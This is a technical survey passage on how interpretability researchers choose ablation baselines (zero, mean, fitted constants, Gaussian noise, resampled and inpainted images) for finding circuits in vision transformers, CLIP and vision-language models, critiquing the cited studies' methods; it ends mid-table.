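In a small experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2B, zero and mean ablation of the same head changed a feature's activation in opposite directions. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into separate features, and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase repeats. Zeroing one head in layer 12 cut this feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a simple circuit of one head driving one feature. Mean ablation of that head raised the activation by 7%. The experimenter trusted the mean-ablation result, but the averages came from the same artificial prompts, all of which contain a repetition,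 so they may have kept some of the head's usual response to repetition. The experiment covered one layer of one model, measured the effect sizes in a single run, and did not test activations from other inputs.

Experimenters must also choose whether to average each token position separately or pool all the positions. In photographs, the sky tends to be at the top and the main object in the middle. Separate averages keep these patterns, so the ablated component still outputs something typical of each position. A pooled average gives every position the same vector, which removes the patterns along with the content of the particular image. This ablation is more thorough, but its output may be further from what the later layers normally receive.

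Li and Janson describe a problem with averaging activations separately at each position in text. If only the longest prompt in a dataset reaches the last position, the average there is that prompt's own activation, which identifies it. They avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Images cut into a fixed number of patches don't have this problem. Li and Janson also never overwrite the first token, a padding token, because it can't take in information from later tokens and is therefore the same for every prompt. This precaution doesn't carry over to a vision transformer's class token, which starts out the same for every image but then collects information from all the patches. Leaving it alone would leave much of the image's information in place.

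Even a carefully chosen average may be a value that the component never produces. Suppose a component outputs +1 for animals facing left and −1 for animals facing right, and the later layers use only the square of this number. The square is 1 for every image, so the direction the animal faces doesn't affect the model's output. The average is 0, so zero and mean ablation both give the later layers a 0, which they never receive from a real image. Both methods would make the component look important, even though replacing its output with a constant 1 would change nothing.

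### Fitting the constant

Li and Janson propose finding such a constant by optimisation. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with

a* = argmin E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

where M(x) is the full model's output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is a loss that measures the difference between them. The average E is over the inputs in D. In their experiments, L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the fitted constant keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the originals.

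Li and Janson justify this by distinguishing two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes the information the component carried about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a zebra head with its output stuck at the value for "horse" provides evidence for a horse rather than only leaving the model unsure. A replacement can do further damage by creating combinations of activations that never occur together in training. All constants delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any difference in loss between them to spoofing.

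Let g(a) be the expected loss with the component fixed at a. No constant gives a lower expected loss than a*, because a* is defined as the value that minimizes g. The losses from zero ablation, g(0), and mean ablation, g(ā), therefore can't be lower than g(a*). Neither can the expected loss from using activations from random other inputs, because it is an average of g over many values, and an average can't be below the minimum. The argument doesn't cover a replacement matched to the current input, such as the activation from the same photograph with the zebra edited out, because that still carries information about the photograph.

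In practice, the experimenter has to search for a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which usually gets well below the mean's loss but may not reach the true minimum. They tested the method on GPT-2-small, a language model, with prompts in which two people go to a shop, one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. They ablated each of its 156 attention heads and MLP blocks separately:

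| Constant | Average loss | Median ratio of fitted constant's loss to this loss | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Fitted | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, a better constant removed about two thirds of the loss under mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. The last column compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from matched prompts, which differ only in the names. Zero ablation agreed least with the matched-prompt ranking. Li and Janson regard matched prompts as the best of the earlier methods, but their ranking isn't known to be correct, so agreement with it is only modest support.

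The fitted constants also gave lower losses for whole circuits in GPT-2-small. In a test on the larger GPT-2-XL, the researchers chose a layer and replaced the outputs of all later attention layers at the last token with fitted constants. When the chosen layer was about layer 35 of 48 or later, the loss was below 0.01, so the model had by then moved almost all the information it needed to that token.

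All the reported experiments use GPT-2 language models, so they don't show how large these gaps would be in a vision transformer. The definition applies to any network, but an experimenter using images would have to make several choices.

One choice is how many constants to fit. Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each position when they ablated single components, but only one per component when they tested circuits. ViT-Base has 144 heads and 197 tokens, and each head outputs 64 numbers per token before mapping them into the residual stream. A separate constant for each head at each position would require about 1.8 million fitted numbers, compared with 9,216 for one constant per head. Fitting more numbers gives the optimiser more ways to improve the score that have nothing to do with the circuit. Li and Janson also fitted each head's constant before that mapping, so that it couldn't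 add anything in directions the head itself never uses.

The choice of images matters as much for a fitted constant as for an average. If D contains only zebras, the full model predicts "zebra" every time, and the optimiser may find a constant that pushes any image towards "zebra". The loss would then be close to zero even if the ablated component normally provides the evidence, because the constant supplies the shared answer without any information about the individual photograph. A set with many different classes largely prevents this.

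Li and Janson acknowledge two other limits. If a component always carries strong, specific information, there may be no neutral value to replace it with, so some spoofing remains. A fitted constant might also activate a mechanism that the full model doesn't use for the task, and the circuit would then get credit for that mechanism. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because maintaining many unused mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The best constants also depend on which other components are ablated, so the experimenter has to refit them for each candidate circuit. This makes the method impractical for searches that remove one edge at a time, but it works with searches that learn the circuit and the constants together.

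### Constants in CLIP

Most of the CLIP studies here use one constant without comparing it with others. Gandelsman and colleagues used averages over the ImageNet validation set and measured accuracy on the same set. They ablated the MLP blocks, and also ablated the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four attention layers, then fell sharply.

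They also used mean ablation to reduce a bias in CLIP. The Waterbirds dataset places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, and CLIP often misclassifies a waterbird on land. The researchers ablated the heads that seemed to specialise in locations and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that CLIP classified worst. This accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% in ViT-L. Ablating ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five trials, so a fair part of the gain may not depend on choosing location heads. In the largest model, ViT-H, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

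These experiments replace only a component's direct contribution to the output, so the later layers still receive its real activations. The mean is a good choice here because CLIP's output depends almost linearly on a direct contribution, apart from the final normalisation, and Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant under squared error when the dependence is linear. Using zero would also remove the head's average contribution, which would shift each class's score by roughly the same amount on every photograph and could favour some classes for no good reason. In a circuit test, the altered activations pass through many non-linear layers, so these experiments don't show that averages would work as well there.

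In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of ablation to look for gender bias. They replaced the direct contributions of four of the 384 heads in CLIP's ViT-L with averages over their whole evaluation set, 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions. Their measure of the association between gender and predicted profession fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose from 64.30% to 64.72%. The model labelled 29.6% of female doctors as doctors, up from 13.4%, but its accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points.

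Random sets of four heads from the same layers left the association at 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002 over ten runs. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen heads, because the researchers set the selection thresholds using the same bias measure. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain a drop of more than nine of those standard deviations. A similar attempt with age barely changed the result, from 0.224 to 0.222.

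Mean ablation also depends on which images are averaged. If most of the photographs show men, a gender head's average leans slightly towards "man", and mean ablation gives every image that lean. The method can't detect a head that outputs nearly the same thing for every image, even if that output favours some professions. Yasser and colleagues note that early layers in CLIP are close to their averages, so they looked only at the last four layers.

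Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used zeros in *Dyslexify* to protect CLIP from typographic attacks, in which somebody adds a misleading word to an image, such as "banana" on a picture of a firearm. They ranked the attention heads by how much attention the class token pays to written text. In that order, they set each head's contribution to the class token to zero if this improved accuracy on attacked images. They stopped once accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by 1%, or after ten heads in a row hadn't helped. The resulting circuits contained at most 10.1% of the heads. Zeroing these heads raised accuracy on attacked images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet by up to 22.06%, and lowered accuracy on the ordinary images by less than 1%.

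Zeroing heads is reasonable for a defence, because the accuracy limit excludes any head whose removal lowers accuracy too much. But the resulting circuit is a less reliable list of the heads that read text. If later layers also depend on a text-reading head's average output, zeroing that head could lower ordinary accuracy enough to end the search, leaving the head out of the circuit.

Hufe and colleagues also tested the circuit by changing attention weights instead of substituting a constant. They set the share of attention that the class token gives itself in these heads and rescaled its attention to the patches to make up the rest. Attacks became less effective as this share increased. The heads already shift attention in this way depending on whether the image contains text, so this may be a more natural way to switch them off than using a vector of zeros. *Not All Attention Heads Are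 What You Need* (2025) also ablates CLIP heads by changing their attention weights.

*The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) zeroes each of 96 heads in CLIP's text encoder in turn and records how well the phrase "No evidence of pleural effusion" still matches a chest X-ray. With one phrase and one X-ray per model, the scores can't separate a head's role in negation from the effect of losing the constant offset it usually adds. Replacing each head's output with its average over similar phrases with and without "no" would test negation better.

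### Three replacements in a vision-language model

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, compared several replacements on the same heads. They divided visual reasoning questions into steps, labelled each step with one of eight functions, such as recognising objects or doing arithmetic, and trained classifiers to find the heads whose activations best identify each function. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they then altered the top 10% of heads for each function in three ways. They multiplied the heads' outputs by 0.001, which is almost zero ablation, or replaced them with activations from a question about a different function, or with the average over all questions about that other function. Another language model judged the answers. These are the percentages correct for five of the functions:

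| Function | Near zero | Another question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects and scenes | 16.67 | 20.45 | 17.39 |
| Understanding text | 62.96 | 35.79 | 35.19 |
| Recalling facts | 57.14 | 12.86 | 10.00 |
| Mathematics | 2.43 | 17.07 | 37.17 |
| Inference | 0.00 | 14.32 | 3.80 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that all three methods cause substantial damage, and this is true for most functions. But the functions damaged most differ by method. With near-zero outputs, the model still recalls facts more than half the time but can hardly do mathematics. With averages, it does much better at mathematics than at recalling facts.

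The choice of averaging set may explain some of this. The researchers wanted the replacement to be as different as possible, so they used vision questions for language functions and the other way round. For example, they replaced the output of the heads for recalling facts with those heads' average output on questions about recognising objects. For the mathematics heads, they used the average on questions about visual knowledge. These averages therefore carry information about a different task, and Li and Janson would count some of the damage as spoofing. An average over all eight functions would be closer to ordinary mean ablation.

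The researchers also report a control for only one of the three methods. When they scaled down an equal number of random heads, the model still answered 65.85% of the mathematics questions correctly, so the near-zero result depends on which heads they chose. Inserting activations from a different task, one of the other two methods, might do a lot of damage whichever 10% of the heads they chose.

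## Adding Gaussian noise to image tokens

In many studies of vision-language models, experimenters add noise to the vectors that represent the image and use the resulting activations as the baseline, instead of a constant. The noise is usually Gaussian, often with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer). The model usually loses the right answer as a result. The experimenters then restore clean activations one component at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

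### Causal tracing, from text to images

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced this procedure as causal tracing, to find where the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

1. Run the model, store every activation and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with noise added to each token of "The Space Needle". The embedding e becomes e + ε, where each number in ε has mean 0 and standard deviation 3σ, and σ is the standard deviation of embeddings over a body of text.
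3. Repeat the noisy run with one activation restored to its clean value, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the three probabilities of "Seattle".

Later studies usually report recovery, which uses the same scale as the faithfulness score. A recovery of 0 means the restored run does no better than the noisy one, and 1 means it matches the clean one.

Over 1,000 facts, with ten draws each, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single MLP block did almost nothing. Restoring ten neighbouring blocks at the subject's last token helped most when they were centred on layer 17 of 48, raising the probability to 15.0% and recovering about 0.35 of the loss. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. Researchers still trace language models with noise at 3σ, as in *Knowledge Editing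 for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted the method to BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. BLIP turns a picture into 577 vectors. The tokens in its question encoder attend to these vectors through cross-attention, and a decoder writes the answer. On questions about colour, the researchers corrupted all 577 vectors and restored clean states in the encoder and decoder, one layer and token at a time. They multiplied the vectors by noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 5 instead of adding noise at 3σ.

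Restoring clean states had much effect only in the last of the encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may not use the image until the end, or that the last layers may override the earlier ones. BLIP's design makes the second explanation plausible because cross-attention brings in the image at many layers. After a clean state is restored early on, later layers mix in additional noisy image information, which doesn't happen to a state restored in the last layer.

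### How much noise to add

Meng and colleagues found that noise at σ did too little damage to show which activations repaired it. Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ was strong enough but gave smaller effects than Gaussian noise, as expected, since its standard deviation is only about 1.7σ. Noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings also gave usable results with smaller effects.

Palit and colleagues tested BLIP on 200 images, varying the standard deviation of their multiplicative noise from 0.1 to 30. Average recovery fell as the noise grew, then levelled off, and was negative at a few settings. They chose 5 so that recovery would be neither trivial nor impossible. That choice is sensible for getting a readable result, but it doesn't show that the layers found at 5 are the ones the model normally uses.

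A rule taken from text may also remove less information from an image. At 3σ, the noise has nine times the variance of the embeddings, so the original signal supplies about a tenth of the variance in each noisy token. A subject such as "The Space Needle" has only a few tokens, but a zebra might cover 60 image patches. If all 60 share a feature, averaging over them reduces independent noise from 3σ to 3σ/√60, or about 0.39σ, so in principle much of the evidence for a zebra would remain. If the model's accuracy still falls to chance, part of the reason may be that it can't handle such unusual input, just as Hooker and colleagues' original network failed on the photographs that retrained networks could classify.

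### Noise and word swaps in language models

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic comparison of noise with symmetric token replacement in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They either added noise at 3σ to the key words or replaced them with related ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

They first repeated the search for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts and restoring several neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. Recovery had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with word swaps. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many blocks they restored together.

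They then looked for the attention heads that GPT-2-small uses to name the recipient of a gift. Noise and word swaps identified different sets of heads, whichever measure of recovery they used. The circuit's name mover heads copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names moved this attention to the other name but otherwise left the pattern intact, whereas noise split it, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other.

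Restoring the output of the heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suggest, on evidence they call tentative, that noise pushes the model out-of-distribution and disrupts the components that should respond to the restored one. Restoring a component could then fail to recover the answer even if that component works correctly.

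The methods could also disagree because they remove different information, in which case both results could be correct. Swapping one landmark for another preserves the information that the image shows a landmark, just as replacing a zebra with a horse preserves the information that it shows a four-legged animal. Noise removes that information too.

Word swaps sometimes gave sharper peaks than noise did, up to four times as sharp for addition and subtraction in the language model GPT-J. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible and accept noise where no suitable replacement exists. They warn that noise could give illusory results but don't claim that it did.

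### NOTICE and its pairs of photographs

Golovanevsky and colleagues took up this warning and looked for an equivalent of word swaps for images. Their method, NOTICE, uses matched pairs of real pictures, such as the puppy and the goat on grass, which they call semantic image pairs. They made the pairs from three existing datasets:

| Dataset | Pictures | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
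| SVO-Probes | Photographs labelled with a subject, verb and object | One of the three | A child or a lady crossing a street |
| MIT-States | Objects in different states | The state | A modern or an ancient building |
| FER-2013 | Small greyscale photographs of faces | The emotion | A happy or an angry face |

They turned each pair into a question with two possible answers, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?", and kept 500 questions per dataset that BLIP answered correctly. This filter was quite selective for SVO-Probes, where BLIP got only 16.1% right under a rule that required the exact wording. They then restored the output of one MLP or attention block at a time, at one text token, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

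In both BLIP and LLaVA, another vision-language model, image pairs showed strong effects for MLP blocks in the middle layers. With Gaussian noise, only the last MLP layers stood out. Noise also gave no clear pattern in the attention blocks, while the pairs showed an effect at the token for the correct answer.

To check whether the result depended on their datasets, the researchers made corrupted images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It repainted part of the clean photograph, for example so that a man sat on a chair instead of on sand. In BLIP, the pattern was very similar to the one from the SVO-Probes pairs. Some edits had visible faults, such as extra fingers.

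### Whether the middle layers are the right answer

Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer image pairs partly because earlier work had found middle-layer MLP blocks to be important. But one of their main sources for this, Meng and colleagues, found those blocks by adding Gaussian noise. If noise is unreliable, that finding can't be the standard for rejecting noise, especially since the middle-layer peak shrank when Zhang and Nanda swapped words instead. Other studies that Golovanevsky and colleagues cite found that middle layers hold a lot of task information, but a model doesn't necessarily use that information to answer, and nobody knows which layers BLIP depends on for these questions.

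Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge that backgrounds can also vary within a pair, but reply that vision transformers recognise objects in many settings. They don't always do so; CLIP often misclassifies waterbirds photographed on land. The Stable Diffusion check is a better defence because repainting keeps much of the original photograph. The similar pattern in that check makes it less likely that backgrounds produced the result.

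The check can't rule out an effect of the competing answer. If a goat replaces a puppy, a restored component has to overcome evidence for "goat", while a noisy image may contain no such evidence. Both curated and generated pairs add a competing answer, so their results could agree with each other and differ from those with noise even if each method worked properly. The strength of the noise may matter too. Golovanevsky and colleagues don't report their noise level or vary it, so their comparison doesn't show whether weaker noise would also have pointed to the middle layers.

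Tests with Gaussian noise sometimes identify the middle layers as important, rather than the last ones. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the pixels of 500 photographs and asked two models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, whether a named object was present. Restoring attention outputs at the last token had a strong effect in the middle layers, and this token's attention to the object rose sharply around layer 15. Golovanevsky and colleagues had tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with image pairs and found its image-sensitive heads in layers 14 to 20, so the two methods broadly agree.

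This might be because the noise was added at different stages. Noise added to the pixels still passes through the image encoder, whereas noise added directly to the embeddings can produce vectors that the encoder wouldn't produce from any image. But the two studies also used different questions and restored different groups of tokens, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding noise to the image tokens and the key words of the question revealed no important layers, even when ten layers were restored together. A modified tracing procedure identified early MLP layers as important by restoring only one layer at a time.

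### Why researchers still use noise

An experimenter can add Gaussian noise to the tokens of any image without a second photograph, labels or a choice of replacement object. The noise can be increased until the model fails. This makes the method practical for large comparisons across models, and Zhang and Nanda allow for it where natural substitutes are lacking, which is common with images.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied five models that sometimes report objects that aren't in the picture. They added Gaussian noise at 3σ to every image token, calculating σ separately for each image. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell to about 50% (chance). They then restored one attention or MLP block at a time on 1,000 questions per model. Blocks whose restoration had more effect on questions the model normally answered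 correctly formed a "grounding pathway", and those with more effect on questions where it normally hallucinated formed a "hallucination pathway". Together, the two pathways contained 26 to 48 blocks, depending on the model.

The best evidence for these circuits comes from a test without noise. Liu and colleagues scaled down the outputs of the hallucination pathway on intact images, though in LLaVA they scaled down only its ten strongest blocks. Hallucinations fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Scaling down random blocks in three of the models slightly increased hallucinations on average. Using noise as the baseline therefore identified blocks that affect hallucination on ordinary images, though another baseline might have identified a better or more complete set. Liu and colleagues varied the threshold for including a block in the circuit, but they didn't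 test any other corruption or noise level.

Accuracy at chance doesn't make the noisy run neutral either, since a model that always answers "no" also gets half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right. Four of the five models always answered "no" when Liu and colleagues set the grounding pathway's outputs to zero. If noise had the same effect, the noisy run would already be right whenever the object was absent, so restoring a block couldn't correct any of those answers.

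Two other studies from 2026 do compare corruptions, both at the level of pixels. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the image given to Qwen3-VL-4B with uniform noise, an all-black image or an all-white image, then restores the text tokens' clean activations at every layer. On questions about relations and locations, the model's accuracy after restoration differed by about one point or less across the three replacements. On recognition, it was 81.9% with noise and 91.7% with either black or white. The paper calls the recovery robust, which fits the overall pattern but not the ten-point gap in recognition. Restoring so many activations at once leaves the corrupted image little influence, so the differences could be larger when restoring a single component.

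In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) corrupted images with blur or the kind of noise used in diffusion models, then restored single tokens inside the image encoders of six vision-language models. The size of the effects depended on the corruption. The average recovery from the most influential token was 0.54 with noise and 0.80 with blur in Qwen-2.5, but 0.95 with noise and 0.64 with blur in LLaVA-1.5. Noise also gave less repeatable results. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for Qwen-2.5 was 0.38 with noise and 0.09 with blur.

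Their main finding, which held for both noise and blur, was that a token's recovery was almost unrelated to how much its patch overlapped the object, with correlations below 0.1 in every model. However, they measured overlap as the area shared by the patch and the object's bounding box divided by the total area the two cover, so a patch lying entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 0.05. One of their examples of an influential but poorly placed token scored 0.049, so it may have been on the object. The agreement between noise and blur on this measure is therefore weak evidence that the choice of corruption doesn't matter.

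## Using other images and edited images as counterfactuals

In resample ablation, the baseline comes from a second image, either another photograph or an edited copy of the first. Replacing one image's activations with the other's leaves anything the two images share in place, so the test can only detect what differs between them.

The options below hold more and more fixed, for a photograph of a zebra on grassland:

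| Second image | What it removes | What survives | Do token positions correspond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random photograph | Nearly everything specific to the first | Features common to most photographs | Same grid, unrelated content |
| A photograph with a different answer, such as a horse | The zebra, and anything else that happens to differ | Whatever the two photographs share, such as four legs | Same grid, objects in different places |
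| The same photograph with the zebra painted out | The zebra | The background, including any evidence it gives for "zebra" | Yes |
| The same photograph without a word that somebody wrote on it | The word | The zebra and the background | Yes |

In a standard vision transformer, the 57th token always covers the same part of the frame, so activations can be copied between images by position. But that token may show a zebra's ear in one photograph and sky in another, so it may not play the same role in both. Some vision-language models produce more tokens for larger images, so the two images need to have the same dimensions.

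### Activations from a random photograph

Suppose an experimenter tests a zebra circuit by filling the complement with activations from a random ImageNet photograph that happens to show a goldfinch. This removes the zebra from the complement but adds evidence for a goldfinch, which Li and Janson would call spoofing.

When components outside the circuit take their values from other photographs, the test result can depend on whether they all use the same one. Suppose the circuit adds 6 to the score for "zebra", and ten heads outside it each add 1 to the score of whatever class they detect. If all ten take their values from one goldfinch photograph, "goldfinch" gets 10 and beats "zebra", so the circuit fails the test. If each head takes its value from a photograph of a different class, ten classes get 1 each, "zebra" wins, and the same circuit passes. Using one photograph keeps the values outside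 the circuit consistent with each other, while using ten avoids a strong competing class but gives later layers a mixture that no image would produce.

Repeating the test with many random photographs averages out the effects of the competing content in any one of them. Resampling the register tokens did little harm in Parodi and colleagues' experiments, but those tokens held little information that the tasks needed, so the result doesn't show that resampling is harmless for components that carry the answer.

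A random photograph can belong to the same class as the original, in which case the "ablated" components still support the right answer. If all classes are equally common, this happens on average once in 1,000 draws with 1,000 classes, but once in ten draws with ten classes. Experimenters can prevent this by accepting only images with a different answer.

### Photographs with a different answer

Nikankin and colleagues compared visual and textual circuits in Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. For their baseline, they used random prompts from the same task with a different answer. They measured the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the other prompt's answer, then looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%.

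The same rule holds very different amounts fixed across their five tasks:

- **Arithmetic:** each image shows a sum such as "56 + 14" on a white background, so two images differ only in the characters.
- **Spatial ordering:** computer-generated scenes contain coloured objects, and the model names the colour of the object in a given position.
- **Counting:** generated images show several kinds of object, and the model counts one kind.
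- **Factual recall:** the model sees a person or a landmark and answers a question about them, such as which country the landmark is in.
- **Sentiment:** generated scenes look happy, sad or neutral.

Replacing one landmark image with another also changes the weather, the viewpoint and the surroundings, whereas replacing one sum with another changes little besides the numbers. A component that responds to the weather, viewpoint or surroundings can appear in the factual recall circuit if it affects the answer. A component that detects only that the picture shows a landmark will tend to be left out of the circuit, since both images show one.

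Token positions are also harder to align in images than in text. Nikankin and colleagues discarded prompts that didn't fit a fixed template, so each position in the question always holds the same type of word. No template can do this for the objects in a photograph. If the bananas to be counted are in the top left of one image and the bottom right of another, a head that detects bananas matters at different positions in each. Their method averages each component's importance across prompts, separately for each position, so such a head would get a diluted score at many positions instead of a high score at one.

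This dilution, as well as the larger number of image tokens, may help explain why their visual circuits needed a larger share of the components than their textual ones. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations. They found that position matters when comparing circuits. A text position has no equivalent image patch, so they ignored positions when comparing the components that process the data. Even then, the visual and textual circuits shared almost none of these components beyond what chance would produce. The overlap was 12% at the question positions and 38% at the last token, where the positions do correspond.

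Image pairs that differ in one labelled respect, such as those in NOTICE, hold more fixed than this, but each pair is still two separate photographs. Keeping the same grass, light and camera angle requires editing the original.

### Painting out the object

Żukowska and colleagues call their search method Vi-CD (visual circuit discovery). Their painted-out photographs come from ForAug, a dataset built from ImageNet by segmentation and inpainting. For each class, they took 128 photographs that the model classified correctly and paired each with its painted-out version. They tested a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open version of CLIP.

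The search then removes edges one at a time:

1. Run the model on both versions of each photograph and store what every attention head and MLP block adds to the residual stream.
2. Start with every edge carrying activations from the real photograph.
3. Switch one edge to the activation from the painted-out version and measure the change in the logit for the class.
4. If the change is smaller than a threshold, leave the edge switched. Otherwise, restore it.
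5. Go on to the next edge, leaving all earlier removals in place.

At any stage, the input to a component v is

input to v = Σ [i_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) · r_u(x̃)]

where the sum is over all earlier components u with an edge to v, r_u(x) is what u adds to the stream for the real photograph, and r_u(x̃) is what it adds for the painted-out one. The indicator i_uv is 1 if the edge is still in the circuit and 0 if the search has removed it.

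Earlier removals stay in place, so the order in which the search tests edges can affect which ones remain. If two edges carry the same evidence and either is enough, the search can remove the first one it tests and must then keep the other. The threshold varies by class, and the researchers chose the values to keep more than 80% of the model's performance.

ViT-B has roughly 2,000 edges of the types Żukowska and colleagues allow, so the near-perfect circuits with fewer than 10% of them have at most about 200 edges. They also compared Vi-CD with EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of every edge from gradients instead of removing each one. Vi-CD's circuits were about ten times sparser than EAP-IG circuits of similar accuracy, and the pattern was the same on OpenCLIP. A tenfold gap must involve Vi-CD circuits well under the 10% limit, since ten times 10% would be the whole graph. Vi-CD requires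 more computation because it has to test every edge at least once.

These results concern ways of searching for a circuit, so they don't show whether inpainting is a better baseline than a grey square, an average or another photograph. In their appendices, Żukowska and colleagues compare two pruning criteria, five sample sizes and random sets of edges, but they don't compare inpainting with any other way of corrupting the images for the class circuits.

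Some evidence does suggest that the circuits carry information about the objects. Circuits for two breeds of corgi shared far more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which was most similar to the circuits for other weapons. The circuits also affected a separate task, in which OpenCLIP had to match harmless photographs with captions, some of which had danger-related words inserted. The model ranked one of these altered captions too highly for 11.68% of the photographs. Suppressing the weapon direction along the edges of three weapon circuits cut this to between 4.86% and 5.69%. Suppressing it along as many random edges cut the rate to about 9%, so a large part of the benefit, but less than half, came from intervening regardless of which edges were chosen.

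The choice of photographs also affects which edges appear in a circuit. The researchers extracted 20 circuits per class from different samples, and about a third of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Agreement between runs rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 to 128 photographs. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

### The husky recognised by snow

Żukowska and colleagues keep the same background in both versions of the photograph because they want circuits for recognising the object, without pathways that detect its usual surroundings. If an edge carries only background information, its activation is the same for both versions, so switching it has no effect and the search removes it. This separation is exact only for the input tokens, because after the first attention layer the grass tokens may already contain information about the zebra.

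In *Back to the Baseline* (2024), Picard, Boissin and colleagues, who compared 11 pixel baselines, object to using inpainting to test attribution maps. Their example comes from a well-known case in which a classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

Suppose a classifier recognises a husky only by the snow. An accurate attribution map ranks the snow highest, so a deletion test removes the snow first. The inpainting model fills the gap to match the rest of the picture, which puts snow back in. The classifier's score doesn't fall, so the test gives the accurate map a poor score. When the test reaches the dog, the inpainting model replaces it with snow too, adding more of the evidence the classifier uses.

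Picard and colleagues also argue that a filler generated from an image will always contain some information about that image. In another of their examples, one attribution method selects randomly scattered pixels and another selects pixels in a more structured pattern. A diffusion model restores nearly the same picture from both masks, so the two methods get the same deletion score. The test then measures what the diffusion model can reconstruct rather than which pixels the classifier needs. For these reasons, they prefer baselines that don't depend on the image, although they allow that generated fillers may become reliable as they improve.

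Żukowska and colleagues ask which connections carry the information that the object adds, given its background, while Picard and colleagues ask which parts of the image the model relies on, whatever they are. By design, a filler that preserves the background isolates what the object adds, so it can't show whether the model also relies on the background.

Different baselines can lead to very different circuits. Suppose the score for "husky" is 8 with both dog and snow, 5 with snow alone, 3 with the dog alone and 0 with neither. If the baseline is the image with the dog painted out, its score is already 5, so the circuit only has to account for the remaining 3. Leaving out every edge that carries information about snow doesn't change the score. If the baseline removes both dog and snow, the circuit has to account for all 8, and leaving out the snow edges lowers the score by 5. Both circuits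 can be correct, but it would be wrong to describe the first as how the model recognises huskies.

In the extreme case, the model uses only the snow, so painting out the dog doesn't change its answer. The search can then remove every edge, and the empty circuit still classifies the images perfectly. Experimenters can detect this by reporting the model's accuracy on the painted-out images. Żukowska and colleagues' results suggest that this didn't generally happen on OpenCLIP, since the other search methods had low accuracy until they kept far more edges. If backgrounds alone had been enough, even a poorly chosen circuit would have scored well. Low accuracy doesn't rule out a partial contribution from the background, though, like the 5 in the example.

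ForAug could also help to answer the second question. It combines objects with new backgrounds, so an experimenter could keep the husky and replace the snow. Comparing the resulting circuit with the one from painted-out dogs would directly measure how much the background pathways matter, but Żukowska and colleagues didn't run this test.

### Editing one region for a vision-language model

An edit can also change one detail and leave the object in place. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used such edits to study safety verdicts. In one pair, the question is whether it is safe to cross at a traffic light, and only the light is meant to differ between the images. Two annotators checked that each image and each question was harmless on its own and that the answer depended on combining them.

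The researchers ran three vision-language models on both images and copied activations between the safe and unsafe runs, in both directions. At each layer of the language model, they tried three sets of tokens: the image tokens that overlap the edit, the critical word in the question, and the last token of the input, from which the model produces its answer. Depending on the model, between 15 and 25 of the 60 pairs passed their filter for correct judgements.

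Copying the edited region had a substantial effect in early layers. The effect then shrank to almost nothing, and copying the last token became effective instead. They recorded the first layer at which copying the last token from the safe run recovered more than half of the difference in the verdict:

| Model | Number of layers | Image pairs | Text pairs |
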